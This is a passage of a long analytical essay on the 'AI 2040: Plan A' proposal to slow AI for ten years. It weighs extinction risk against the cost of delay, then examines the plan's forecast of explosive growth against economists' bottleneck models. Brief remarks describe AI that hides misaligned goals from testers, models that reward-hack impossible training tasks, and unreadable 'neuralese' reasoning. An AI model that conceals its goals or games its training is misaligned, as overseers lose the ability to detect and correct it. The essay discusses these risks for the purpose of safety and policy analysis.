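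Many informed people give figures in this range or below it, and Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* lists some of them. In a forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. AI experts in the same tournament put it at 3%, and AI researchers in a separate survey gave 10% with no date. If a race carried only the superforecasters' 0.38% risk, a ten-year delay that removed all of it would be worthwhile only if d were below 0.04%.

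These forecasts, however, cover every possible future, including those in which governments step in or nobody builds superintelligence, so the same people might give a higher figure for an unrestrained race. The tournament also took place in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

Globaia compares the figures with the yearly risk that people tolerate from a single dam, about 1 in 10,000. The superforecasters' estimate works out to about half the dam risk a year and the experts' to four times the dam risk, for a disaster that would affect everyone. This is a good reason to spend heavily on safety. But a limit on tolerable risk leaves out what people lose by waiting, so it cannot settle whether a ten-year delay is justified.

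### What the ten years would buy

A delay helps only if people use it to make AI safer. Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why companies could not keep fixing problems as they appear, as OpenAI presumably would after the Hugging Face hack. He answered that some failures stay hidden until it is too late. A capable AI with the wrong goals might realise this and hide it until it no longer needs to, so researchers cannot rely on finding faults in tests and fixing them.

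He also expects safety to add to the cost of AI, as seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car. Today's models reason largely in written text, which researchers can read. Future models might instead pass complicated internal states to themselves, which researchers call neuralese. If neuralese were five times more efficient, a company in a race could hardly do without it, but a company with several years to spare could keep the readable design. Time would also let companies clean up their training data. Some of the coding exercises are impossible to solve honestly, so a model earns its reward only by cheating, and companies in a race do not make removing them all their highest priority.

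*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the effort people put into safety, and how much extra they can spend on it, matter more than how long the slowdown lasts. This seems right, since a decade in which companies carried on as before would mostly be wasted. If so, the choice of ten years matters less than the title *AI 2040* suggests.

Under the formula, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than d × (1 − p_delay). With the risk at 15%, that threshold is 0.85 percentage points a year if d is 1% and about 2.6 points if d is 3%. A year might easily achieve that early in a slowdown, when researchers are fixing obvious faults, but later years probably achieve less. Kokotajlo said that the group's modelling gave an optimum not very different from ten years, though he could not remember the number, and that ten was also "a nice round number".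 He would wait longer if alignment research were going badly, and less time if it were going well and the next government were about to end the deal anyway.

### The cost to people not yet born

Philosophers and economists weighed speed against safety long before Plan A. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what humanity loses by developing advanced technology slowly. He imagined future people settling the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, with ten billion people around each star. On those assumptions, humanity loses about a hundred trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

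Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters more than speed, even though it looks like an overwhelming argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades would waste a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction would waste all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

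Bostrom's d in the formula is roughly one billionth a year. For anyone who agrees with him, delay is better if a race is even slightly riskier than Plan A, and it hardly matters whether the wait is ten years or a hundred. But this result depends on counting people who will never exist if things go wrong. Bostrom noted that someone who cares mainly about people who exist, or will exist anyway, would have to weigh speed and safety differently, because people alive now might not live to see the benefits.

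### Growth against extinction

In "The A.I. Dilemma", which he circulated in 2023, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how long people should keep using AI if it brings both rapid growth and a risk of extinction. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year it is used. People can switch it off at any time, after which consumption stays where it is and the risk disappears.

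The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones used a standard utility function,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where c is consumption, ū reflects the value of being alive at all, and γ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of happiness. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

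People should switch the AI off once the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction. Jones took the present American value to be about 6. Richer people have more to lose by dying, so the value rises as the economy grows. With γ at 1, it reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times higher and the total risk of extinction so far is 33%. With γ at 2, people should stop after about four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57% and the total risk is about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never switch the AI on, whichever of these values γ has.

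So a small change in γ, an assumption about people's tastes, changes the recommended policy from reckless to very cautious. With γ around 2, a value economists often use, even infinite consumption would improve on present life by only about a sixth, by Jones's numbers. If the AI Futures Project is right that Plan A makes the economy 200 times larger in the 2030s, people would already have nearly all of that improvement, and racing for more would be foolish.

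Jones extended the model to AI that also lowers the death rate, and found that people should then accept much larger risks even when γ is high. Extra wealth adds little to the happiness of people who are already rich, but extra years of life could be as good as earlier ones. A person who cared only about how long they lived would take up to a 50% risk of dying now for a chance to double their lifespan.

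### The people who die while waiting

In "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026), Bostrom deliberately considered only people alive today and assumed that superintelligence might cure ageing. He compared building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejected the comparison to Russian roulette that Kokotajlo would use a few months later.

In his simplest calculation, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, but could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country. Building it would therefore lengthen the average life unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97%.

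That figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but Plan A offers a third choice, which is to build it later. At present death rates, roughly 8% of people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. If those deaths are the only loss from waiting, the value of delay is 0.85 × 0.92, or about 0.78, so delay is better than racing if racing carries more than about 22% risk. Even for people who care only about those already alive, then, the break-even point is close to the one for a d of 1%. It would be lower if expert-level AI improved medicine during the delay.

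Individuals differ widely from this average, though. An eighty-year-old with an even chance of living another ten years should prefer the race unless its risk exceeds about 57%, while a healthy teenager should prefer to wait if the risk is much above 15%. Bostrom found that giving extra weight to the worst off, including the old and the sick, favours moving sooner.

In Bostrom's fuller models, safety improves with time, and the best delay ranges from none to many years, depending on how dangerous superintelligence is at the start and how quickly researchers make progress. For many settings, he recommends going quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Plan A also stops just short of superintelligence to work on alignment. But it takes about five years longer to reach that point and then waits about five more,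 so Bostrom's paper supports where Plan A pauses more than how long the whole delay lasts. He also warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Why the authors reject a shutdown

If delaying AI is good, a longer delay might be better. Plan S, which halts the development of more capable AI, has been proposed in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that would hold back superintelligence until people can develop it safely, and a series of stages for getting there. Supporters of Plan S accept its downsides because they think racing is riskier.

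If a thirty-year shutdown cut the risk of catastrophe to 5%, it would beat Plan A only for people patient enough to have a d below about 0.56%. Bostrom's 2003 argument therefore favours Plan S, provided the shutdown lasts.

Plan A doubts that a deal to slow AI would last. If a deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, a made-up but not absurd figure, it would have a 60% chance of surviving ten years and a 21% chance of surviving thirty. The history of arms control gives some reason for pessimism, and if a deal collapsed after twenty idle years, the race would resume with little gained from the delay.

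Alexander adds three other dangers of waiting in *Introducing Plan A*. One is hidden compute. The group estimates that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing AI chips, so a country that cheated as much as possible might keep 1.5%. A secret project of that size would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Under Plan A, the open projects keep improving and governments can adjust their speed to stay ahead of a secret project, while under Plan S the open projects stop and the secret one catches up.

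Technological progress would also weaken the deal over time. Chips and algorithms improve every year, and a model that needs a data centre the size of a city today may one day need only the computers of a university department. Inspectors could not find every system that small. Alexander thinks stopping this entirely might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. A shutdown that also closed the most advanced chip factories would last longer, but it would be harder to negotiate, and a small hidden stock of chips would become more valuable as everybody else's wore out.

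His last worry is that a delay would prolong people's exposure to dangers AI might protect them from, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and collapsing birth rates. He thinks these matter much less than dangerous AI over the next five years. As a delay goes on, the risk from AI falls and the accumulated risk from the other dangers grows, until more waiting does more harm than good. He expects that point to come after decades rather than centuries, so if this were the only worry, the pause could be longer than Plan A's.

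Kokotajlo grants that Plan S would spare people most of the upheaval of the 2030s. Much of the disagreement is about how long a treaty can last, and no one has tested that for a technology as profitable as AI. AI 2040 bases its figures for secret projects on its own modelling, and the arms-control record is mixed enough to support either side.

### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, prefers Plan S for a different reason. Mowshowitz quotes him calling Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubting that it would work as written. Soares thinks that people who work on alignment together with AIs will probably settle on wrong answers. He believes honest researchers would conclude that nobody can build a safe superintelligence with anything like present methods,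 but he expects people to ignore this and push ahead.

But he thinks Plan A might produce enough evidence to persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he believes "has a shot". If humanity were especially competent and lucky, it could make that switch and survive, so attempting Plan A "doesn't look completely fatal" to him.

Soares and Kokotajlo expect the plan to fail at much the same point. Kokotajlo's greatest fear is that regulators will approve AIs that seem safe but are not, most likely in the first years, while the regulators are still inexperienced. He thinks this is much less likely than Soares does. But Soares's pessimism doesn't make racing a better choice than Plan A. If the risk were 70% under Plan A and 95% in a race, delay would still be much better at a d of 1%, because a good outcome would be six times as likely.

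Pessimism about alignment makes the case for Plan A over Plan S harder to make. As Mowshowitz says, alignment has to be difficult enough that people need Plan A and easy enough that they can solve it before the deal falls apart. If it is easier than that, the delay is a waste, and if it is harder, they will reach 2040 without a solution. The plan allows them to keep waiting, but they would then depend on a deal lasting for decades, and AI 2040 objects to Plan S for the same reason.

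### Whether superintelligence is near

All of this assumes that somebody is about to build superintelligence. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, pointed out in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the plan's supporters and opponents mostly disagree about whether that is true. Buterin would side with the opponents if he were confident that AI is an ordinary technology, and would be closer to Plan A if he were confident that superintelligence is coming by 2030. He calls the plan naive, but less naive than the alternatives. He says he has no idea which view of AI is right.

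The formula can take this doubt into account. Suppose that superintelligence is near with probability q, and that a race would then carry a 50% risk and Plan A a 15% risk. Suppose also that if it is not near, AI carries no such risk and a slowdown only postpones its benefits by ten years, and that those benefits are equally valuable in both cases. Delay is then better if q is above about 26% at a d of 1%, or about 67% at a d of 3%. The true thresholds are probably lower, because ordinary AI would bring smaller gains, so people would lose less by waiting for them. But a slowdown would also cost money and, its opponents say, reduce liberty. Mowshowitz believes superintelligence is coming soon, but he thinks Plan A would be a very large mistake if it were not coming before 2050.

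Buterin suggests that both sides agree now on events that would show AI is not an ordinary technology, such as unemployment above 25% or a super-pandemic, and promise to consider a slowdown more seriously if enough of them happen. Both sides could accept this because each expects to be right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts anyone would keep the promise, since AI companies have already rushed past several things people used to call red lines. These events might also come too late, because in a fast intelligence explosion, unemployment could still be low when AI research is already automated.

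The AI Futures Project expects companies to build AI that is smarter than people within one to ten years. Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, partly because AI can finish increasingly long coding tasks alone. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of these tasks, has found exponential growth for years. Kokotajlo thinks the growth has since sped up, though he said in July 2026 that this was hard to confirm, because models had become too capable for METR's benchmark and the group had mostly stopped publishing scores. He also considers revenue. AI that could do every job might earn $40 trillion a year, and he guesses that its makers would be earning perhaps $1 trillion to $4 trillion a year when they first built it. Anthropic would pass that within two years if its recent growth continued, which he does not expect, and OpenAI's slower growth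 would lead to similar sums in the early 2030s. Revenue is weaker evidence than task length, because companies can also earn more by selling today's kind of AI to more customers.

On the other side, the writer Ramez Naam thinks that each improvement in AI takes so much more effort than the last that a rapid takeoff driven by software alone is improbable. The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, so he could accept an early date and still reject the danger. Neither gives a year in the remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI", published by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2024, is the largest survey about dates. The researchers who answered it gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2116, which suggests that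 many of them had not thought it through. They also answered in 2023, when AI agents could do very little of the work they do now. METR's trend is more concrete. If it continues, 2047 looks late for AI to outperform people at AI research, but the trend comes from coding tasks and cannot show how soon AI will surpass people at everything else.

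## How the scenario gets fast growth from a slowdown

The break-even formula leaves out whatever people gain while they wait for superintelligence, and Plan A projects that those gains will be enormous. In its scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032 and by a little over 80% in each year from 2033 to 2039, compared with about 3% in a normal year. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez read out a line from the scenario saying that no time in history has felt less like a slowdown.

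Plan A slows how quickly AIs get smarter. It limits the number of AIs much more loosely, and most of the growth comes from having more of them.

### Humans, but cheaper and faster

Kokotajlo thinks stopping AI at top-expert level, which it reaches in about 2035 in the scenario, makes the economics fairly simple. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would invent, but an expert-level AI does jobs people already do, only faster and for less money. An economist can therefore treat it as a very large addition to the workforce.

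It takes about twenty years to raise and educate a new worker, and the world's population grows by about 1% a year. An AI needs training only once, so a company with a model that can do an accountant's job can run as many copies as it has chips for. Kokotajlo expects this artificial population to grow as fast as factories can make chips and robots, doubling once or twice a year.

That is roughly what happens with chips now. The research group Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new global AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. Part of this growth comes from better chips. Broadcom, which supplies one of the main families of AI chips, shipped about 65% more of these chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the computing power it shipped doubled.

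The scenario needs a slightly faster trend to continue until 2034. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Hamamoto reports that when the deal begins, 0.001% of the world's compute is about 2,800 H100-equivalents, so the total is about 280 million. By 2034 the total is 60 billion, a 214-fold increase, which means nearly tripling every year for five years. At about 700 watts each, 60 billion actual H100s would need about twelve times as much electricity as the whole world now generates. The scenario therefore depends on much more efficient chips, and probably also on robots building power stations.

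### Desk work first, then physical work

The artificial workforce starts with desk jobs, because software can do them without a body. Automating desk jobs alone would not make the whole economy grow very fast. An AI architect might design a thousand houses a day, but builders would still take as long to build each one.

The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) distinguishes between bottleneck work, which an economy must expand to keep growing, and supplementary work, which it can grow without. In the example of the houses, building is a bottleneck. He finds that if AI can do all economically valuable work given enough compute, the economy eventually automates all the bottlenecks, while people may still do some of the supplementary work.

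Robots remove the physical bottleneck in Kokotajlo's account. In the scenario, robot production takes off in 2032, three years before AI reaches top-expert level. According to AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an AI able to do cognitive work could soon do physical work too, because the machinery it needs is relatively straightforward to build. Expert-level AIs could also help design the robots and run the factories that make them. But this expansion into physical work is more speculative than the growth in desk work, because general-purpose robots, unlike chips, have not had decades of rapid growth.

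### A worked example

Suppose that AIs do 1% as much work as people, that this amount doubles twice a year, and that people keep doing the same amount. An AI that works ten times as fast as a person counts as ten workers. The AIs match people's output when their work has grown a hundredfold, which takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings, or about 3.3 years.

| Years from start | AI work (human work = 1) | AI share of all work | Growth in all work over the year |
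|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 4% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 14% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.64 | 39% | 41% |
| 4 | 2.56 | 72% | 117% |
| 5 | 10.24 | 91% | 216% |
| 6 | 40.96 | 98% | 273% |

For two years, the total's growth would look normal to almost anyone, even though the number of AIs quadruples each year. Later, people do so little of the work that the total grows almost as fast as the number of AIs, which rises 300% a year. Kokotajlo likewise says that the artificial population has little effect while it is a small part of the economy, but that once it has overtaken the human population, the whole economy grows at approximately the same rate as the artificial population.

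The starting point matters little compared with the speed of doubling. If AIs at first did only 0.1% as much work as people, rather than 1%, they would catch up about twenty months later. If their work doubled once a year rather than twice, catching up from 1% would take 6.6 years instead of 3.3.

### From more workers to more output

An office that hires ten times as many people without buying any more computers won't get ten times as much done. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that gives an economy's output for any amount of each input. A common textbook version is

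Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), L is labour, A is the level of technology, and α is usually about one third. If labour quadruples and nothing else changes, output grows only about 2.5-fold. If labour and capital both quadruple, so does output.

Today a country can build machines much faster than it can add workers. As it adds machines, it has fewer people to run each one, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. This is why a rich country can't grow at 50% a year just by investing more. But if machines can do people's jobs, factories can produce labour as well as capital. The economy can then keep reinvesting part of its output in chips, robots and factories, and keep growing quickly without a larger population or better technology.

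Technology would probably improve too. In the scenario, vast numbers of expert-level AIs do research, and the pause restricts work on smarter AI without stopping work on medicine or materials. Kokotajlo's simple account leaves out these improvements, which would make growth faster.

Restrepo reaches a similar result for the long run. Once AI can do all the work, he finds, output becomes linear in compute and labour, which in simplified form means

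Y ≈ a × Q + b × L

where Q is compute, L is human labour, and a and b are constants. When Q is small, the economy depends mainly on people. When Q is large, doubling it almost doubles output. This supports the last step of Kokotajlo's argument, but it describes where an economy ends up and leaves open how many years it takes to get there.

AI Frontiers estimates the speed without relying on trends in compute. It uses input–output tables, in which the American government records what every industry buys from every other. To make more robots, for instance, factories need more steel and electronics, and the firms that supply those need more machinery of their own. The tables give an idea of how quickly an automated economy could reproduce all of its equipment. By this estimate, physical output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now.

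That estimate is close to the growth in Plan A, and the agreement is useful because the methods differ. But the estimate is for an economy that machines already run completely, while growth in the scenario passes 80% in 2033, when people still do much of the work.

### The scenario's figures

The AI Futures Project published the scenario with a supplement, "Economics of Plan A", and an interactive growth explorer. Dean led the economic modelling. Hamamoto notes that the authors are uncertain about the model's numbers and confident only in the broad picture, in which AI transforms the economy and governments can build up enormous public funds.

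80,000 Hours gives growth of about 85% "by 2032–33", while Hamamoto gives about 50% for 2032. The two figures are consistent if the higher one is for 2033, when the scenario's American growth rate rises above 80% and levels off. Growth of 85% a year is a little slower than the annual doubling people often mention when describing the plan, and the difference becomes large over ten years.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
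|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 50% | 21 months | 58 |
| 70% | 16 months | 202 |
| 85% | 14 months | 470 |
| 100% | 12 months | 1,024 |

AI 2040: Plan A forecasts that the world economy will grow 200-fold in the 2030s, an average of about 70% a year. (A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that the footnote mistakenly said "200x orders of magnitude".) The phrase "doubling every year" implies 1,024-fold growth over a decade, about five times the forecast.

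Average growth is below 80% because the decade starts slowly. Growth of 50% in 2032 and 82% in each of the next seven years would make the American economy about 100 times larger. For the world economy to become 200 times larger, other countries would have to grow faster than the United States, or growth in 2030 and 2031 would also have to be very high. Poorer countries often grow faster when they can adopt technology that exists elsewhere.

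In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander promises Tyler Cowen growth of more than 100% a year. Growth in the scenario is slightly lower, but this hardly weakens his argument.

These figures measure output adjusted for inflation, but they don't mean that people would have 200 times as much of everything. Hamamoto points out that in the scenario, cognitive labour and manufactured goods become very cheap, while land becomes more expensive because nobody can make more of it. Even a family that could afford many robots might be unable to buy a house by the sea.

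### Do the figures fit the mechanism?

Hamamoto also reports that the share of work done by AIs and robots in the scenario, measured by economic value, rises from about 20% in 2032 to about 85% in 2035. They go from doing a quarter as much work as people to doing 5.7 times as much. If people's own work stayed constant, the machines' work would have to grow about 23-fold in three years, or one and a half doublings a year. That rate is in the middle of Kokotajlo's range and very close to the growth rate of compute in the scenario.

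The total work done by people and machines would then grow about 5.3-fold between 2032 and 2035, while output would grow about sixfold at the scenario's growth rates. Kokotajlo's simple account therefore explains nearly all of the growth in this period.

The multiplying machines explain less of the growth at the beginning. If they had been multiplying at the same speed before 2032, they would have added only about 15% to total work that year, while the scenario has 50% growth. The rest would have to come from other sources, such as new technology or companies using their existing equipment better. That is a lot to expect in a year when AI is still below top-expert level and robots have just begun to spread.

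After 2035 the simple account gives more growth than the scenario does, rather than less. By then machines do most of the work, and if their numbers kept rising at the same rate, the economy would soon almost triple every year. In the scenario, growth stays at a little over 80% a year until 2039 because governments decide to hold it down.

### Why governments would limit growth

Growth in the scenario becomes so fast that governments worry it will destabilise the world, and they effectively limit it to about one doubling a year. Kokotajlo says that this limit is not one of Plan A's core principles.

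In Alexander's example of the danger, America grows by 150% a year and China by 100%. Within ten years America would become about nine times larger relative to China [(2.5 ÷ 2)^10 = 9.3], and "could easily crush its rival". The same ratio between growth rates does far less harm at ordinary speeds. If one country grows by 4.5% a year and another by 3%, the faster one gains only about 16% on the other in ten years. China would see a ninefold shift coming, and might attack or leave the deal while it still could. An economic race could therefore break the deal that had ended the race to superintelligence.

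A shared limit solves this problem only if both countries can reach it. Suppose America grew at the limit of 100% a year and China managed only 60%. Over ten years, America's economy would grow relative to China's by a factor of (2 ÷ 1.6)^10, which is also 9.3, so the limit would not have narrowed the gap. Such a gap is less likely under Plan A, because companies have to publish their AI research and firms in many countries catch up with the leaders. China is also very good at building factories. But if it fell behind anyway, the two governments would have to negotiate something else, such as a lower limit for the country in front.

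Alexander also worries about what people could make in such an economy. Someone might use technology that cures cancer to design a biological weapon, and inspectors could easily miss the weapon among so many new factories. This risk is the main reason for confining AI-run industry to special economic zones. He adds that the zones would keep 200-storey factories away from people's homes.

### How the permits work

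The countries in the deal limit the production of chips and robots to fourfold growth a year each. A government can count chips and robots, but it can't directly cap its economy's growth at 100% because it only learns the growth rate afterwards. Fourfold growth is two doublings, the top of Kokotajlo's range for the artificial workforce. Output grows more slowly because machines do only part of the work at first, some things such as land cannot increase, and countries need not reach the fourfold limit.

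Governments enforce the limit with cap and trade, which many already use for pollution. Each government decides how many robots and how much compute its country may have, and issues permits to match. Nobody may run a robot or an AI chip without one. Companies can buy and sell permits, so the permits go to whoever expects to earn the most from them. When demand rises, permits become more expensive, but the number of machines stays the same. The government spends most of the permit fees on the citizen's dividend.

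In 2032 the American limits are 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. A company would pay this much only if it expected the robot to earn at least $200,000 more than it cost to build and run, so the limits are preventing a great deal of production that would otherwise be profitable. This is why AI 2040: Plan A says the economy would grow faster without them.

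The growth forecast doesn't depend on the first robots being especially good. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 80 million robots would be one for every two workers. But AIs and robots together do only about a fifth of the work that year, as much as 40 million people do. So unless most of the robots arrive late in the year, the average one does at most half of a person's work by value.

Chips are easier to control than robots. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, and inspectors already watch them under the deal. Many more companies could build robots, and governments would have to agree on what counts as one. A humanoid machine that carries boxes clearly needs a permit, but it is less clear whether a self-driving lorry or an automated crane does. Companies would have good reason to dispute the unclear cases, because each permit costs $200,000.

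Fast growth could also make ordinary electronics a problem. Plan A leaves consumer hardware alone at first, because there isn't enough of it in one place to train a dangerous AI. If factories made far more of it, somebody might collect a large amount without anyone noticing. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on Alexander's blog, the proposal is to act if consumer hardware production looks likely to reach about twice its current level. Governments could then require permits for consumer chips, have manufacturers redesign the chips so they can't train AI, or do both, requiring permits for the old chips and setting no limit on the new ones.

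### Growth and the danger of a restart

The compute that makes people rich in the 2030s would also make a collapse of the deal very dangerous. In the scenario, the world has about 214 times as much compute in 2034 as in 2029. Kokotajlo guesses that research speeds up with the square root of compute. If so, a race that restarted in 2034 with all of these chips would go about 15 times faster than a race in 2029. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen estimates a steeper effect, with a tenth of the compute making an intelligence explosion six times slower (likely range 3.5 to 8).

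Tom Davidson calls this extra compute "dry tinder". Larsen responded to the criticism the day after the scenario came out by suggesting that somebody write a version of Plan A that holds AI back mainly by limiting compute instead of algorithms. He thinks such a deal would be easier to enforce.

If countries built chips half as fast, they would also be poorer, because they would have fewer AI workers and the boom would come later and be smaller. The size of the loss depends on the doubling rate. In the worked example, AIs take an extra 3.3 years to catch up with people at one doubling a year instead of two, which suggests that the loss could be large. Plan A's growth depends on building new data centres, so a reader who supports it for the sake of growth should hope that the plan to destroy them in a crisis would work.

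### If AI stopped improving today

Kokotajlo makes a much more modest claim about Plan S, the shutdown. In the version his group considers, countries forbid new AI models but let companies keep using the existing ones and build more data centres to run them. He told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that even if AI progress had stopped completely at that point, the next twenty years would bring a change comparable to the internet and would "look extremely cyberpunk".

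His reason is that people have hardly begun to use the AI they already have. Companies could write software that gets more out of existing models, build new kinds of business around them, and reorganise old businesses. New technology has often worked this way. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to rebuild their factories.

The claim is plausible, but it does little to support Plan A's growth figures. American productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3% in the decade after 1995, when computers and the internet spread through business. If existing AI had an effect of that size for twenty years, people would end up about a third richer than without it. Plan A forecasts a 200-fold increase in ten years. Growth that fast requires AI to improve until it can do nearly every job, so that factories can make workers. Today's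 models help people with their work and do some of it for them, but people would still be the bottleneck in most of the economy.

Kokotajlo thinks this difference explains why growth of 50% a year sounds fantastical to most people. He says they picture a future with more copies of the current Claude and better software around it, and that they are right to expect much slower growth from that kind of AI.

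## Whether economists find the growth credible

Most economists expect AI to bring far less growth than Plan A forecasts. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to imagine that AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the economists forecast American growth of 3.5% a year. In Plan A, it is more than 80% for most of the 2030s.

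Coey (2026) writes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the two sides disagree mainly about bottlenecks, which economists also call weak links.

### How one slow task limits output

Computers are the obvious precedent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's point that a desktop machine today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American growth stayed at about 2% a year, because people still had to do the many things computers could not.

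Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti have built a model of this. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat output as a combination of tasks:

Y = (w₁ × X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + w₂ × X₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, each X is the amount of one task that gets done, and the weights w add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited amount of one task gives unlimited output. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and a limited amount of any one task keeps output finite, however much of the others gets done.

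Suppose that housebuilding consists of design and construction, with equal weights and a σ of 0.5. The formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂)

With one unit of each task, output is 1. Ten times as much design raises output to 1.8, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and unlimited design raises it to 2. Even an AI that could design houses instantly would therefore only double the number of houses.

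The whole economy's output grows by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is the share of today's economy that AI takes over and does without limit. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited software would add about 2% to output at a σ of 0.5. Half of all paid work makes up about a third of the economy, so if AI did that work without limit, output would rise by half at the same σ. At a σ of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, it would rise by only about a fifth.

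Kokotajlo's account of the boom adds AI work to human work, as if either could always replace the other. The weak-links model allows this within a single task, but a surplus of AI accountants doesn't relieve a shortage of electricians.

Nobody can observe σ directly. Studies of how easily machines replace workers nearly always find an elasticity below 1, with recent estimates between about 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower still, because those estimates include the effect of switching tasks from workers to machines. They also note that the share of income going to information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as the amount of computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other things, that share should have kept rising as computing became cheaper.

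### How small the bottleneck has to be

In the housebuilding example, the architects do nothing once AI has replaced them, so output only doubles. If they all became equally good builders, twice as much construction would get done, and output would quadruple.

The table extends this to a whole economy in which AI does some tasks without limit and people do the rest. It shows output as a multiple of today's, assuming that workers now receive 60% of all income and that those who change jobs are as good at their new work as the people already doing it.

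| Share of today's economy that still needs people | Workers stay, σ = 0.3 | Workers stay, σ = 0.5 | Workers move, σ = 0.3 | Workers move, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 2 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 20 | 43 | 240 |
| 1% | 7 | 100 | 430 | 6,000 |

Weak links therefore don't make Plan A's 200-fold growth impossible. If displaced workers move to other jobs, AI would have to take over about 95% of today's economy to reach that growth at a σ of 0.5, or about 98% at 0.3. But the table makes the scenario look easier to achieve than it would be, because no real AI does unlimited work and millions of office workers could not all become good nurses and electricians within a few years.

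### How fast machines take over

Jones and Tonetti agree that automation drives growth. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. Machines improve faster than people, so the economy gains whenever machines take over a task from people. Growth then funds research, which leads to more automation.

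They simulate this process at two speeds. In the first, AI continues the historical trend in American business, where machines have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

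A model that produces infinite income clearly no longer describes the real world. Still, the simulation shows that weak links can delay explosive growth for decades without preventing it.

The speed depends heavily on what share of the remaining human tasks machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti put this share at 1.7% for American business at the start of the simulation and 4% for the computer industry. In Plan A's scenario, people's share of all work falls from about 80% to 15% between 2032 and 2035, so machines take over about 43% of the remaining human work each year. That is about 25 times the historical rate for American business and ten times the rate for the computer industry, though the comparison is rough because the scenario measures work by its value and the model counts tasks.

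The historical figures are uncertain. Nobody has kept a record of which tasks machines took over in which year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. They call this a "heroic measurement" and label the paper preliminary. Even if the figures were wrong by a factor of two or three, the scenario would still be far outside past experience.

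Coey thinks past experience may be the wrong guide. The model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, whereas companies would have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers that can grow much faster than the population. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's results with a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation moves quickly enough.

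### If robots can do the rest

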